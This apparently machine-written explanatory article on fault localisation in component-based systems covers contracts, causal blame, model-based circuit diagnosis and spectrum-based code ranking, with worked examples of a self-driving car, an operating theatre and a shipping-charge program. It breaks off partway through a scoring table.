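# Finding the Faulty Part of an AI System by Checking Its Components

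## What a failed system can tell us about its parts

Fault localisation means tracing a system's misbehaviour to the defective part. Engineers have long done this for hardware and software, and it now applies to artificial intelligence because developers build many AI systems from several pieces. A self-driving car, for example, has one model for reading camera images and other programs for choosing and following a path. When such a system goes wrong, its operators want to know which piece to repair, and the natural method is to check the pieces one at a time. How well that works depends on whether anyone has written down what each piece should do and how much the pieces affect one another.

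A simplified self-driving car has three components, which are pieces of the system with their own inputs and outputs. The camera model, a neural network trained to find objects in images, produces a list of obstacle positions. A planner turns the list into a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking commands. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, treat every component as a system with components of its own, down to the level where nobody can discern further structure or nobody cares about it. Whoever draws the diagram therefore partly chooses where one component ends and the next begins.

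A specification is a statement, precise enough to check, of what a component or system must do. Suppose the specification for the whole car is that the bodywork stays at least 1 metre from every obstacle. A contract is a specification that sets out what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees if that assumption holds.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model | Daylight and a clean lens | Lists every obstacle, with each position off by at most 0.5 metres |
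| Planner | A list of positions with room to pass between them | A path without sharp turns, at least 2 metres from every listed position |
| Controller | A path without sharp turns, and a dry road | Keeps the bodywork within 0.5 metres of the path |

If all three contracts hold, the car stays at least 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 metre from any obstacle, as the specification requires.

A fault is a defect in a component that can lead to wrong behaviour, and a failure is behaviour of the whole system that breaks its requirement. Avižienis and colleagues call the stage between them an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system. Many faults never cause a failure. The system may overwrite the wrong state before using it, or redundancy in the design may make up for it. If the camera model misplaces a parked van by 0.8 metres and the controller happens to follow the path exactly, the car still clears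 the van by 1.2 metres and nobody notices. A fault can also lie dormant until a particular input activates it. For both reasons, a long run without failures is weak evidence that the parts are sound.

### The assume-guarantee rule

The sum in the car example is a small piece of compositional verification, which means proving a property of a whole system from properties proved separately of its components. Engineers use it because checking the whole system at once is often infeasible. Model checking, the standard automatic method, explores the states that a model of the system can reach, and the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the system. A camera adds to the problem because it has so many possible inputs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) calculate in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that a colour picture of 1000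 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give the simplest rule for putting the separate proofs together. They write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains component M and satisfies assumption A also satisfies property P. They write M1 ‖ M2 for two components running together, and "true" for an assumption that demands nothing. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

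1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ‖ M2 ⟨P⟩

This means that if M1 satisfies P whenever A holds, and M2 guarantees A, then M1 and M2 together satisfy P. M2 guarantees A in any surroundings, including when it is attached to M1, so the combined system satisfies A. The first premise then gives P. In the car, M2 is the camera model, A is the accuracy of its list, M1 is everything downstream, and P is the 1-metre requirement. The conclusion still depends on the camera model having daylight and a clean lens. For a longer chain of components, the same step repeats, and each component's assumption becomes the property that the next one has to guarantee.

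Components that form a loop need more care. The car's movement determines what the camera sees next, so the camera model and the controller depend on each other. Even if each component is sure to meet its guarantee when the other does, both can still fail. Rules for circular cases therefore rely on induction, usually over time, as Păsăreanu and colleagues note in the 2018 paper. The proof shows that all the guarantees hold at the start, and that if they have held up to some moment, they hold at the next.

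### Reading the rule backwards

Suppose the car passes 40 centimetres from a cyclist, so P is false. P would be true if all the premises were true and the argument were valid, so at least one premise is false or the argument is invalid.

A component may have broken its guarantee, for instance if the camera model placed the cyclist 1.1 metres from where she was. Or the environment may have broken an assumption, for instance if fog came down and the camera model's contract covers only daylight. The composition argument can also be wrong. If the controller's engineers measured their half metre from the middle of the car and everyone else measured from the bodywork, all three components meet their contracts, but the sum is off by half the car's width.

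The remaining possibility is that the engineers specified the wrong property. The car might stay a metre from every obstacle and still do harm, because a metre is too little when passing a cyclist at speed. In that case the proof is correct and every component met its contract. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, one that exposes a fault in the specification. They note that people may recognise it only afterwards, from its consequences.

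A bystander would see the same near miss in all these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the log, the record of what each component received and produced during the run. If the log shows a position off by 1.1 metres in clear daylight, that points to the camera model, because its assumption held but its guarantee did not. However, according to *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the same pattern can arise when the contract describes the component's working conditions badly. Algorithms that assign blame from contracts have to accept this ambiguity.

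A broken contract can also be harmless, so whoever finds one still has to show that the breach mattered. In their 2008 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a communication channel made of a sender and a receiver, which must deliver inputs and outputs in matched pairs. Their software worked out an assumption about the receiver that was enough to prove the channel met this requirement. They then swapped in a looser receiver that could accept several messages before producing an output. It violated the assumption, yet the channel still met its requirement because the sender never sent two messages in a row. The assumption had been stricter than necessary, and the software relaxed it until the proof succeeded.

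### Verified parts and tested parts

How far an investigator can narrow the search depends on whether each component's contract was proved or only tested. A proof covers every input that satisfies the contract's assumption, while a test covers only the inputs tried. Păsăreanu and colleagues show the difference on neural networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. They ran the networks on about 2.7 million inputs, identified regions of similar inputs among them, and used a solver to prove that the networks give the right advice everywhere in 125 regions, including at inputs nobody had tried. In another 52 regions they could rule out only particular wrong answers. They had no proof outside these regions, and they recommend a monitor that switches the system to a safe action when an input falls there. When a component is too large to verify, they accept testing instead, which gives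 "only empirical guarantees".

Proofs allow elimination. If engineers have verified the planner and the controller, the log shows that both components' assumptions held, and the composition argument and the requirement are sound, then the camera model is the only suspect left. Tests allow only a ranking of suspects by probability. Suppose that in testing the camera model gives a wrong output on 8% of inputs and the planner and the controller on 1% each, that the three go wrong independently, and that any wrong output sinks the system. All three are right with probability 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9017, so the system fails on about 9.83% of inputs. Given a failure, the probability that the camera model was wrong is

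0.08 / 0.0983 ≈ 0.81.

The planner and the controller were each wrong in about 10% of failures. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because more than one component was wrong in 1.7% of failures. An engineer who inspects the camera model first will usually find a fault there, but in nearly one failure in five its output was correct, and retraining it would not have helped.

The 81% rests on two fragile assumptions. One is that the two components err independently. A crowded junction makes obstacles harder to locate and paths harder to plan, so the camera model and the planner will tend to err together. Hardware components can also fail together, and Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that upsets several at once. In the extreme case, where the planner errs only on inputs that the camera model also gets wrong, one camera error in eight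 comes with a planner error, and correcting the camera model alone would not fix those runs.

The other assumption is that a component has the same error rate inside the pipeline as on its test set. The planner's 1% probably comes from tests on correct lists of positions. In the car it receives the camera model's lists, which contain small displacements and occasional phantom obstacles. If its error rate on those is 6%, the system fails on 14.4% of inputs and the camera model's share of the failures drops from 81% to 56%, although the camera model hasn't changed. Among trained components this sort of dependence, called entanglement, can be so strong that nobody can judge one part without the others.

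### Interventions and the but-for test

An investigator can use probabilities to decide where to look first. To determine what happened in a particular run, the investigator can intervene by replacing one component's output with a corrected one, rerunning the rest of the system, and checking whether the failure disappears. This applies the but-for test, which lawyers have long used. Under this test, as Halpern (2015) puts it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened had A not happened.

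The car example shows two standard difficulties with the test. Suppose the planner works correctly and the other two components' errors both push the car towards the obstacle, so its distance from the obstacle is 2 metres minus the sum of the two errors. A distance under 1 metre is a failure.

| Camera model's error | Controller's error | Distance in the run | Camera model corrected | Controller corrected | Both corrected |
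|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | none | 0.8 m | 2.0 m | 0.8 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | collision | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |

With a single fault, the test works as intended. When both errors are 1.2 metres, each is enough to cause a failure alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Correcting either component still leaves the car too close, so by the but-for test neither is a cause, which is absurd. When both errors are 0.8 metres, neither causes a failure alone, and correcting either one removes the failure. Both now pass the test as causes, so there is no single faulty component to find. An investigator who stops after the first successful correction will leave the other fault in place, and it could combine with a new error to cause another failure.

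Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. In one version, either alone would have burned the forest down, and in the other, the fire needed both. In his harder case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, though everyone would say that she broke it. A machine's faulty part can fail the test in the same way if a backup would have made the same mistake a moment later.

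Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation to deal with such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the event had been different while some set of other facts, possibly empty, stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the event would meet the first two conditions.

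Suzy's throw meets the second condition because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away her throw, the bottle does not break. In the overdetermined run of the car, the two errors together are the cause under the definition, and each is only part of it. In the run with two errors of 0.8 metres, each error is a cause by itself.

The answers depend on how the investigator describes the situation. If the description leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, the investigator cannot tell whether Suzy or Billy broke it. Halpern and Pearl accept this in *Causes and Explanations*, where they define causation so that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a particular model.

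The investigator also has to decide what counts as a corrected output. Suppose the camera model is off by 0.8 metres and the controller by 0.4, and the car passes at a distance of 0.8 metres. With a perfect controller it would have passed at 1.2 metres, so the controller's deviation counts as a cause even though the controller stayed within its contract. One solution is to correct components only as far as their specifications require. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) attributes such a test to Gössler and colleagues. Under this test, a set of faulty components is a necessary cause if the violation would disappear once their recorded behaviour matched their specifications. The controller then needs no correction and no longer counts as a cause.

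A component can also break its specification without causing the failure. *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) takes an example from the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before take-off and the plane goes into a dive. He broke the rules, but the dive came from a part that the maintenance staff should have replaced. The paper's main example is a login protocol in which a user asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine and accepts the majority answer. All three vouch for an attacker's key. Stopping the attack requires correcting two notaries, because if only one is corrected, the two false answers still win the vote.

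So an investigator may have to correct components in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 7 with three components to more than a million with twenty. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first algorithm that provably lists every cause under Halpern's definition and nothing else. It needs a complete, loop-free causal model of the system, and the computation required still grows exponentially in the worst case. In their experiments on randomly generated models with true-or-false variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables.

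## A system in which every part has a contract

Testing every possible group of components quickly becomes impractical. When every component has a written contract, the search can be much shorter, because an investigator can start from the broken requirement and check only the contract terms it depends on. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes such a method for systems in which software controls physical machinery. Its worked example has three abstract components. M1 turns an input i into a value a, M2 turns an input j into a value b, and M3 combines a and b into the output o.

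| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Values in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 ≤ i ≤ 2 | a ≤ 2 | i = 1, a = 2 |
| M2 | 0 ≤ j ≤ 2 | b ≤ 3 | j = 1, b = 7 |
| M3 | a ≤ 5 and b ≤ 5 | o ≤ a and o ≤ b | a = 2, b = 7, o = 3 |

The whole system must keep o at or below 2 when i and j lie between 0 and 2. The contracts ensure this because they require M3 to keep o at or below a, and M1 to keep a at or below 2. In the logged run, however, o is 3.

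### Following the failure backwards

The requirement o ≤ 2 follows from two component guarantees, a ≤ 2 and o ≤ a, so the search begins with them:

1. M1 met its guarantee, because a is 2.
2. M3 broke the guarantee o ≤ a, because 3 is more than 2. Before blaming M3, the search checks its assumptions.
3. The assumption a ≤ 5 holds, but b ≤ 5 does not, because b is 7. M3 is therefore not blamed, and the search moves to the component that supplies b.
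4. M2 broke its guarantee b ≤ 3. Its own assumption holds, because j is 1. The search stops and blames M2.

The paper counts six checks out of a possible ten, treating the two limits on j as one check. Counting them separately gives seven.

Each contract has three possible verdicts. It fails if its assumptions hold but its guarantees do not, it is active if both hold, and it is idle if an assumption does not hold. In this run, M1's contract is active, M2's fails and M3's is idle.

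Suppose b had been 3 with the rest of the log unchanged. M2 meets its guarantee, both of M3's assumptions hold, and o is still higher than a. The search now stops at M3 and identifies it as the faulty part.

M3 gave the same output in both runs, with the same value of a. The verdict changed because a contract with a broken assumption allows any output. Blaming M2 in the first run therefore does not show that M3 works. M3 might output 3 whatever the value of b, in which case repairing M2 would not fix the failure. The log alone is not enough to tell, but an engineer could find out by intervening and running M3 again with a = 2 and b = 3.

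### What the method needs

The software has to know which component terms lie behind each system guarantee. The researchers used Pacti, an open-source program that combines the contracts of components into a contract for the whole system. Pacti removes the internal values as it goes, so that o ≤ a and a ≤ 2 become o ≤ 2. The researchers extended it to record which terms it used each time. The full procedure is:

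1. Combine the contracts two at a time in a fixed order, recording the terms behind each new one.
2. For the broken system guarantee, look up the component terms behind it.
3. Check the component guarantees among those terms against the log.
4. If a guarantee is broken, check that component's assumptions. If they all hold, add the component to the list of faulty ones.
5. If an assumption is broken, find the guarantees of other components that should have secured it, and return to step 3 with those.

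In a system without loops, the search has to end, because each return to step 3 moves it closer to the system's inputs, and the method applies only to runs in which the assumptions about those inputs held. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* proves that the procedure identifies a faulty component if every component has a contract and the log is complete. If several components broke guarantees that the broken system guarantee depends on, and their own assumptions held, the procedure finds all of them. It cannot find faults that cancel each other out, because no system guarantee is broken and the search has no starting point.

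Real logs often lack internal values. When they do, engineers can first combine the contracts of a poorly recorded group of components and treat the group as one component, examining its parts only if the search points to it. The log may also need to record what components tried to do. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two robots that must lift a package together. If one tries to lift and the other does not, a log of successful actions shows only that no lift took place. To assign blame, the investigator needs a record of each robot's attempts.

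*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* draws its main evaluation from Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency. In testing, Alice approached a junction where other cars were already waiting. As it braked, its nose dipped and its laser sensors pointed at the ground, so it briefly stopped detecting the cars. When it stopped, it detected them again, treated them as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them.

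The researchers modelled a simplified version with three components. The perception component had to report every waiting car unless visibility was poor. The planner kept track of Alice's place in the queue, and the tracker let Alice move only when it was first. To make the search harder, the researchers gave each component 100 extra guarantees unrelated to the queue. The model had 656 component terms over two time steps, and the software narrowed these to 50, or 7.6%. Checking those 50 showed that perception had failed to report the cars at the first step.

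The 7.6% figure depends heavily on the padding. Three components with 100 extra guarantees each, over two time steps, account for 600 of the 656 terms, leaving 56 about the junction. If all 50 terms in the 7.6% came from those 56, as the researchers intended, the method filtered out the irrelevant terms but saved little work among the relevant ones. Their other examples were also small or simplified, so they do not show how well the method would work on the full contracts of a real vehicle.

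The finding that perception was at fault also depends on how the researchers wrote its contract, which excluded only poor visibility. If the contract had also assumed level sensors, Alice's braking would have broken that assumption. The search would then have moved to the component responsible for keeping the sensors level, or shown that no component was responsible.

### Why a broken contract is not yet a cause

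Suppose b were 4 in the abstract example, with a = 2 and o = 3 as before. M2 has broken its guarantee, but 4 still satisfies M3's assumption, so M3 has also broken its guarantee by outputting more than 2. Correcting M2 alone would not help if M3 still output 3. The backward search handles this case well. It identifies M3 as faulty and never checks M2, because the guarantee b ≤ 3 was not used to derive the broken requirement.

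A backward search still doesn't test whether correcting a component would have prevented the failure. Answering that requires the but-for test, which investigators often cannot apply because they cannot rerun the system. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013), in *Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis*, had medical devices in mind, where a rerun could endanger a patient. Investigators can instead use the contracts to work out how the run could have gone if the suspected component had behaved correctly.

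In the example, an operating theatre has a laser scalpel and a ventilator, which must never be on together because the laser could ignite the oxygen. A coordinator compares the patient's blood oxygen with a threshold. If the level is below the threshold, the coordinator sends commands to turn the laser off and the ventilator on. Otherwise, it sends the opposite commands. A laser controller and a ventilator controller pass these commands on to the machines.

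In 2010, Gregor Gössler, Daniel Le Métayer and Jean-Baptiste Raclet published a method for rebuilding such runs. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the investigator keeps the recorded inputs and outputs of every component that met its contract and varies the behaviour of the faulty ones. A suspect component is to blame if the system meets its requirement in every rebuilt run in which that component meets its contract.

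Wang and colleagues constructed a counterexample by adding a relay after each controller. They also changed the requirement to cover only the laser, whose relay had to output "on" exactly when the patient's oxygen was at or above the threshold. In their run, the oxygen is 98 and the threshold is 95. The coordinator correctly orders the laser on and the ventilator off, but both controllers pass on the opposite of their orders. The laser relay therefore outputs "off", which breaks the requirement. The ventilator controller is also faulty, but it does not affect the laser.

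The 2010 method blames the ventilator controller anyway. The coordinator and the ventilator relay both met their contracts, so the method keeps their recorded inputs and outputs. This fixes the ventilator controller's input at "off" and its output at "on", which leaves no rebuilt run in which it behaves correctly. A statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so the test for blame succeeds. The method also blames the laser controller for the same reason. That verdict happens to be correct, but the method again reaches it without examining any run in which the controller worked.

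Wang and colleagues concede that their example is contrived. To avoid the problem, they let the effects of a correction travel through the system, using four rules:

- A component that met its contract keeps its recorded output if its input is unchanged.
- If its input changes, it may give any output that its contract allows for the new input.
- A suspect may give any output that its contract allows.
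- A faulty component that is not a suspect keeps its recorded output, whatever its input.

They call a set of faulty components a culprit if the failure disappears in every run that these rules permit, and they look for culprits that would no longer qualify if any component were dropped. In the counterexample, the only such culprit is the laser controller. An investigator could also use a looser standard, blaming a set if the failure disappears in a large enough share of the rebuilt runs.

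The rules also reproduce the verdicts on M2 and M3. When b is 7, M3's contract is idle, so M3 counts as sound. The second rule assumes that M3 would have kept o at or below 2 if M2 had supplied a correct value, so M2 is the culprit. When b is 4, both components are faulty. Correcting M2 doesn't remove the failure, because under the fourth rule M3 outputs 3 again. Correcting M3 does remove it, so M3 is the culprit.

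Either rule may be wrong about what the component would have done. In the first case M3 might have a hidden fault, and in the second it might have given a correct output if b had been 3. Wang and colleagues adopt these rules because a single log contains no better evidence.

Only groups of faulty components need testing, so the amount of computation depends on how many components are faulty rather than on how many the system has.

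### Repair, resilience and liability

In another run of the original operating-theatre system, the oxygen is again 98 and the threshold 95, but the coordinator wrongly orders the laser off and the ventilator on. The laser controller then wrongly turns the laser on, so both machines are running. Correcting either component would have prevented this, and the method of Wang and colleagues returns two culprits, the coordinator alone and the laser controller alone.

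*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems* (Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2019) distinguishes two analyses of such a run. Fault mitigation analysis determines whether correct behaviour by a given set of components would have been enough to prevent the failure, despite the faults of the others. Fault manifestation analysis determines whether the faults of that set would have been enough to cause the failure if all the other components had worked.

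In the operating theatre, correct behaviour by either the coordinator or the laser controller would have prevented the failure, but neither fault alone would have caused it. The laser would have stayed off if only the coordinator had been faulty, and the ventilator would have stayed off if only the laser controller had been faulty.

The question to ask depends on the purpose of the causal analysis. Dimitrova and colleagues consider three purposes: debugging, error resilience and liability. An engineer who wants the system working again can repair whichever component is cheaper to fix, although the other fault remains. A designer interested in resilience would ask which components, if made reliable, could contain the faults of the others. If a patient is burned and the two components come from different manufacturers, a court would probably also want to know that neither fault alone would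 have caused the burn.

Liability can also depend on whether a breach caused harm. Datta and colleagues suggest that a pilot who breaks the rules might lose his licence, but might go to prison if he causes a fatal crash.

Causal analysis is also harder than verification to divide by component. Caltais, Leue and Mousavi (2016), in *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems*, broke a question about causes into separate questions about each component, but only for components that do not communicate. The only earlier work they knew of on compositional verification of causality was by Gössler, Le Métayer and their associates.

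### Does blame lead programmers to the bug?

Researchers have tested contract-based blame on a much larger scale in programming languages. Some languages let programmers attach contracts to pieces of code and check them while the program runs. When a check fails, the error message blames a particular component. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) examined whether following these messages leads to the fault in programs written in Racket, which has an elaborate contract system.

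A program that lists prime numbers illustrates the process. One of its functions, `sift`, should remove the multiples of a given number, but a bug in it makes the program list 4 as a prime. The contract on `sift` requires only that it return a sequence, so the error message blames `primes`, whose contract requires a list of primes. A programmer who finds nothing wrong in `primes` can write a stricter contract for `sieve`, the function whose output `primes` uses, and run the program again. The blame then moves to `sieve`. If the programmer also writes a stricter contract for `sift`, the blame moves to `sift`, where the bug is.

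The researchers automated this process on seven programs with between 10 and 59 components each. They planted one small bug at a time, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They wrote contracts for every component at three levels: no real check, a check on the type of data, and the fullest description of correct behaviour they could manage. The simulated programmer began with a random mixture of levels that was strict enough to produce a blame message. It then raised the contract level of the blamed component, ran the program again, and repeated these steps until it could go no further.

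Of the 43,745 searches sampled, 276 ended at the wrong component. All 276 came from Dungeon, a program that draws maps for a game, and made up 7.4% of its searches. In the other six programs, every search ended at the bug.

The failures in Dungeon came from components that shared a sequence of numbers. In a simplified version, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 30. The first function should take two numbers and the second should take one, and every number they use must be 10 or less. A bug makes the first function take three numbers, all within the limit, so the second function receives 30 and is blamed. Racket's standard contract tools could not limit how many numbers a function may take, so no stricter contract could move the blame to the first function.

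The high success rate came under favourable conditions. The programs were known to be correct before the researchers planted each bug, and the simulated programmer always had a stricter contract ready if one existed. The sample also left out bugs that no contract detected. Lazarek and colleagues point out that many real faults, unlike the planted bugs, may not lie in a single place. They also found that checking a contract can change how a program runs. Testing whether a value belonged to a set could alter the order in which Racket later went through other sets, so they had to replace some data structures for the experiment.

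The 2020 study did not compare blame with other ways of finding a bug. Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2021), in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types*, made that comparison for languages in which some modules declare the types of their data and others do not. A declared type works as a simple contract on the values that pass between modules. They compared three ways of enforcing it:

| Method | Checks while the program runs | Information about the source of an error |
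|---|---|---|
| Natural | Full checks on values that pass between typed and untyped modules | Blames the specific boundary where the mismatch arose |
| Transient | Quick checks inside typed modules, on the outer form of a value only | Blames every boundary on record for the value, sometimes including irrelevant ones |
| Erasure | Only the language's ordinary safety checks | An ordinary error message, with the list of function calls that led to it |

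Erasure is the baseline, and widely used industrial systems such as TypeScript use it. Suppose a library function should return a list but returns another data structure. Natural reports the problem as soon as the function returns and blames the library's boundary. Transient misses the problem if the value goes straight to an untyped module. Under Erasure, no error appears until later code tries to read the value as a list, and the error message then points to that code.

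The simulated programmer in this study adds types to a module that the error message identifies. If the type checker rejects those types, the programmer has found the mismatch. Otherwise, the programmer runs the program again and follows the next message. Across about 72,000 scenarios, Natural was the most useful, followed by Transient and then Erasure. But Natural was only marginally better than Transient, and neither was far ahead of Erasure, so in most scenarios precise blame helped the simulated programmer little more than an ordinary error message. Transient's blame tracking could also add a lot of overhead at run time.

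A later study, *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023), found a larger benefit for mistakes in the declared types, where the contract is wrong rather than the code. Run-time type checks alone were typically less helpful than the language's own safety checks. Combining Natural's checks with blame, so that the error message also identified where the conflicting type and value had met, gave significantly better debugging hints.

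## A circuit and a program diagnosed from their outputs

A contract-based search needs a log of the values that pass between components, but an engineer with a faulty circuit board often has only the board's inputs and outputs, because reading an internal value means attaching a probe to a wire. Model-based diagnosis suits this situation, and it works from a description of what every component should do. A programmer may have only a set of tests, some of which fail. Spectrum-based fault localisation then looks for code that runs more often in failing tests than in passing ones, without using a description of the components.

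### Conflict sets and minimal diagnoses

The standard example of model-based diagnosis is a circuit with three multipliers, M1 to M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, analysed it and independently reached the same account of what a diagnosis is.

| Component | What it computes | Correct value |
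|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| M2 | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| M3 | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

F and G are the circuit's outputs, and X, Y and Z are internal wires. An engineer measures F as 10 and G as 12.

A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given the measurements. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set.

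The correct reading at G leads to another conflict set. If M1 and A1 work, X is 6, and because A1 adds X and Y to get 10, Y must be 4. If M3 also works, Z is 6, and a working A2 would output 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set. This reasoning works backwards from A1's output to one of its inputs, and it doesn't depend on whether M2 works.

A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that would account for the measurements, so it must contain at least one member of every conflict set. It is minimal if no component can be dropped from it. De Kleer and Williams build the minimal diagnoses one conflict set at a time:

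1. Start with the empty set, which means that nothing is broken.
2. The conflict set {M1, M2, A1} rules that out. Replace the empty set with {M1}, {M2} and {A1}.
3. Check these against {M1, M3, A1, A2}. M1 and A1 belong to it, so {M1} and {A1} survive. M2 does not, so combine it with each member in turn, which gives {M2, M1}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A1} and {M2, A2}.
4. Drop {M2, M1} and {M2, A1}, because M1 or A1 alone is already enough.

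Four minimal diagnoses remain, and each implies particular values on the internal wires.

| Minimal diagnosis | X | Y | Z | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1's output is 2 too low |
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1's output is 2 too low |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2's output is 2 too low and M3's is 2 too high |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2's output is 2 too low and A2 adds 2 too many |

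Five components can be working or broken in 32 combinations, and the two readings rule out five of them. The four minimal diagnoses are enough to describe the other 27, because a diagnosis remains possible when another broken component is added to it. The method needs no description of how components fail, so a broken component may output anything, including the right answer. In the worst case, the number of minimal diagnoses can grow exponentially. De Kleer and Williams report that in practice the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults, because one, two or three broken components can usually explain the symptoms.

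### Choosing the next measurement

The table of internal values shows why an engineer should probe X next. If X is 4, M1 is broken. If X is 6, a fault in M1 alone can't explain the readings, and the other three diagnoses remain. Any other value means that M1 and at least one other component are broken. Probing Y would be less useful because Y would be 6 under both single-fault diagnoses, which are the most likely.

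De Kleer and Williams automate this choice in a program called the General Diagnostic Engine. It needs an initial failure probability for each component, 0.01 in their example, and treats failures as independent. A fault in one particular component is then 99 times as likely as a fault in a particular pair. Two single faults and nine pairs fit the readings at F and G. If we ignore the much rarer triple faults, the probability that only M1 is broken is 99 / (2 × 99 + 9) ≈ 0.478, and the probability that only A1 is broken is the same.

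The program then measures the diagnosis's uncertainty by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible diagnosis. Entropy is highest when all diagnoses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For each wire, the program calculates the entropy that each possible reading would leave and averages the results, weighted by how likely each reading is. It converts the average into a score between 0, for an ideal measurement, and 1, for a useless one. X scores 0.28, Y 0.94 and Z 0.97, so the program recommends measuring X.

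In a chain of components, the same calculation leads to a binary search. De Kleer and Williams take four inverters in a row, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If the output is wrong, the best place to probe is the middle of the chain. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, the best place to probe is the wire just after it.

The calculation considers only the next measurement, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation. It can also give a wrong answer a high probability. In the worked example, measuring X gives 6, which raises the probability that A1 alone is broken to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be expensive. An engineer who stopped at 0.9 would replace A1, which was working. The actual faults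 were in M2, whose output was 2 too low, and in A2, which added 2 too many.

These faults cancel at G. The correct reading there made M2 seem less likely to be broken, though it had been as likely a culprit as M1 and A1 when only F was known. Measuring Y gives 4, which shows that M2 and at least one other component are broken. Measuring Z then gives 6, which shows that A2 is also broken. Before these measurements, the program had rated Y at 0.90, meaning it was hardly worth measuring. De Kleer and Williams call the double fault unusual, and the low rating was reasonable for components that fail rarely and independently.

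A measurement can also rule out every existing diagnosis. Reiter considers what would follow if Y read 5 instead, with nothing yet known about X. All four minimal diagnoses imply that Y is 4 or 6, so none of them remains possible. M2 must be broken because its output should be 6. The reading of 10 at F then requires a fault in M1 or A1, and the reading of 12 at G requires one in M3 or A2. This gives four new diagnoses, each with three broken components. Reiter proves that if only one component is broken, repeated measurement just removes diagnoses from the list, but that with several faults, new and larger diagnoses can appear.

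### Ranking code by test results

Programs have far more parts than this circuit, and hardly anyone writes down what each line should do. Spectrum-based fault localisation therefore treats every line as possibly faulty and scores it by the tests that run it. The "spectrum" is the record of which tests ran which lines.

As an example, a shop charges 4 pounds to deliver a parcel and adds 6 pounds if it weighs more than 10 kilograms. Express delivery doubles the total, and members pay nothing. The shop's program has eight lines, and line 3 adds 5 pounds instead of 6:

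1. `charge = 4`
2. `if weight > 10:`
3. `charge = charge + 5`
4. `if express:`
5. `charge = charge * 2`
6. `if member:`
7. `charge = 0`
8. `return charge`

Lines 3, 5 and 7 run only when the condition above them holds. The shop has six tests.

| Parcel | Correct charge | Program's charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, standard, non-member | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| 10 kg, standard, non-member | 4 | 4 | Pass |
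| 2 kg, standard, member | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 12 kg, standard, member | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 12 kg, standard, non-member | 10 | 9 | Fail |
| 12 kg, express, non-member | 20 | 18 | Fail |

The member's 12-kilogram parcel passes although line 3 ran, because line 7 overwrote the wrong charge.

Two of the best-known scoring formulas are Tarantula and Ochiai. Suppose m tests fail and n tests pass, and that a given line runs in f of the failing tests and p of the passing ones. Then

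Tarantula = (f/m) / (f/m + p/n)

Ochiai = f / √(m × (f + p))

Under both formulas, a line scores higher if more failing tests and fewer passing tests run it. Here m is 2 and n is 4.

| Line | f | p | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the faulty line) | 2 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 | 2 / √6 ≈ 0.82 |
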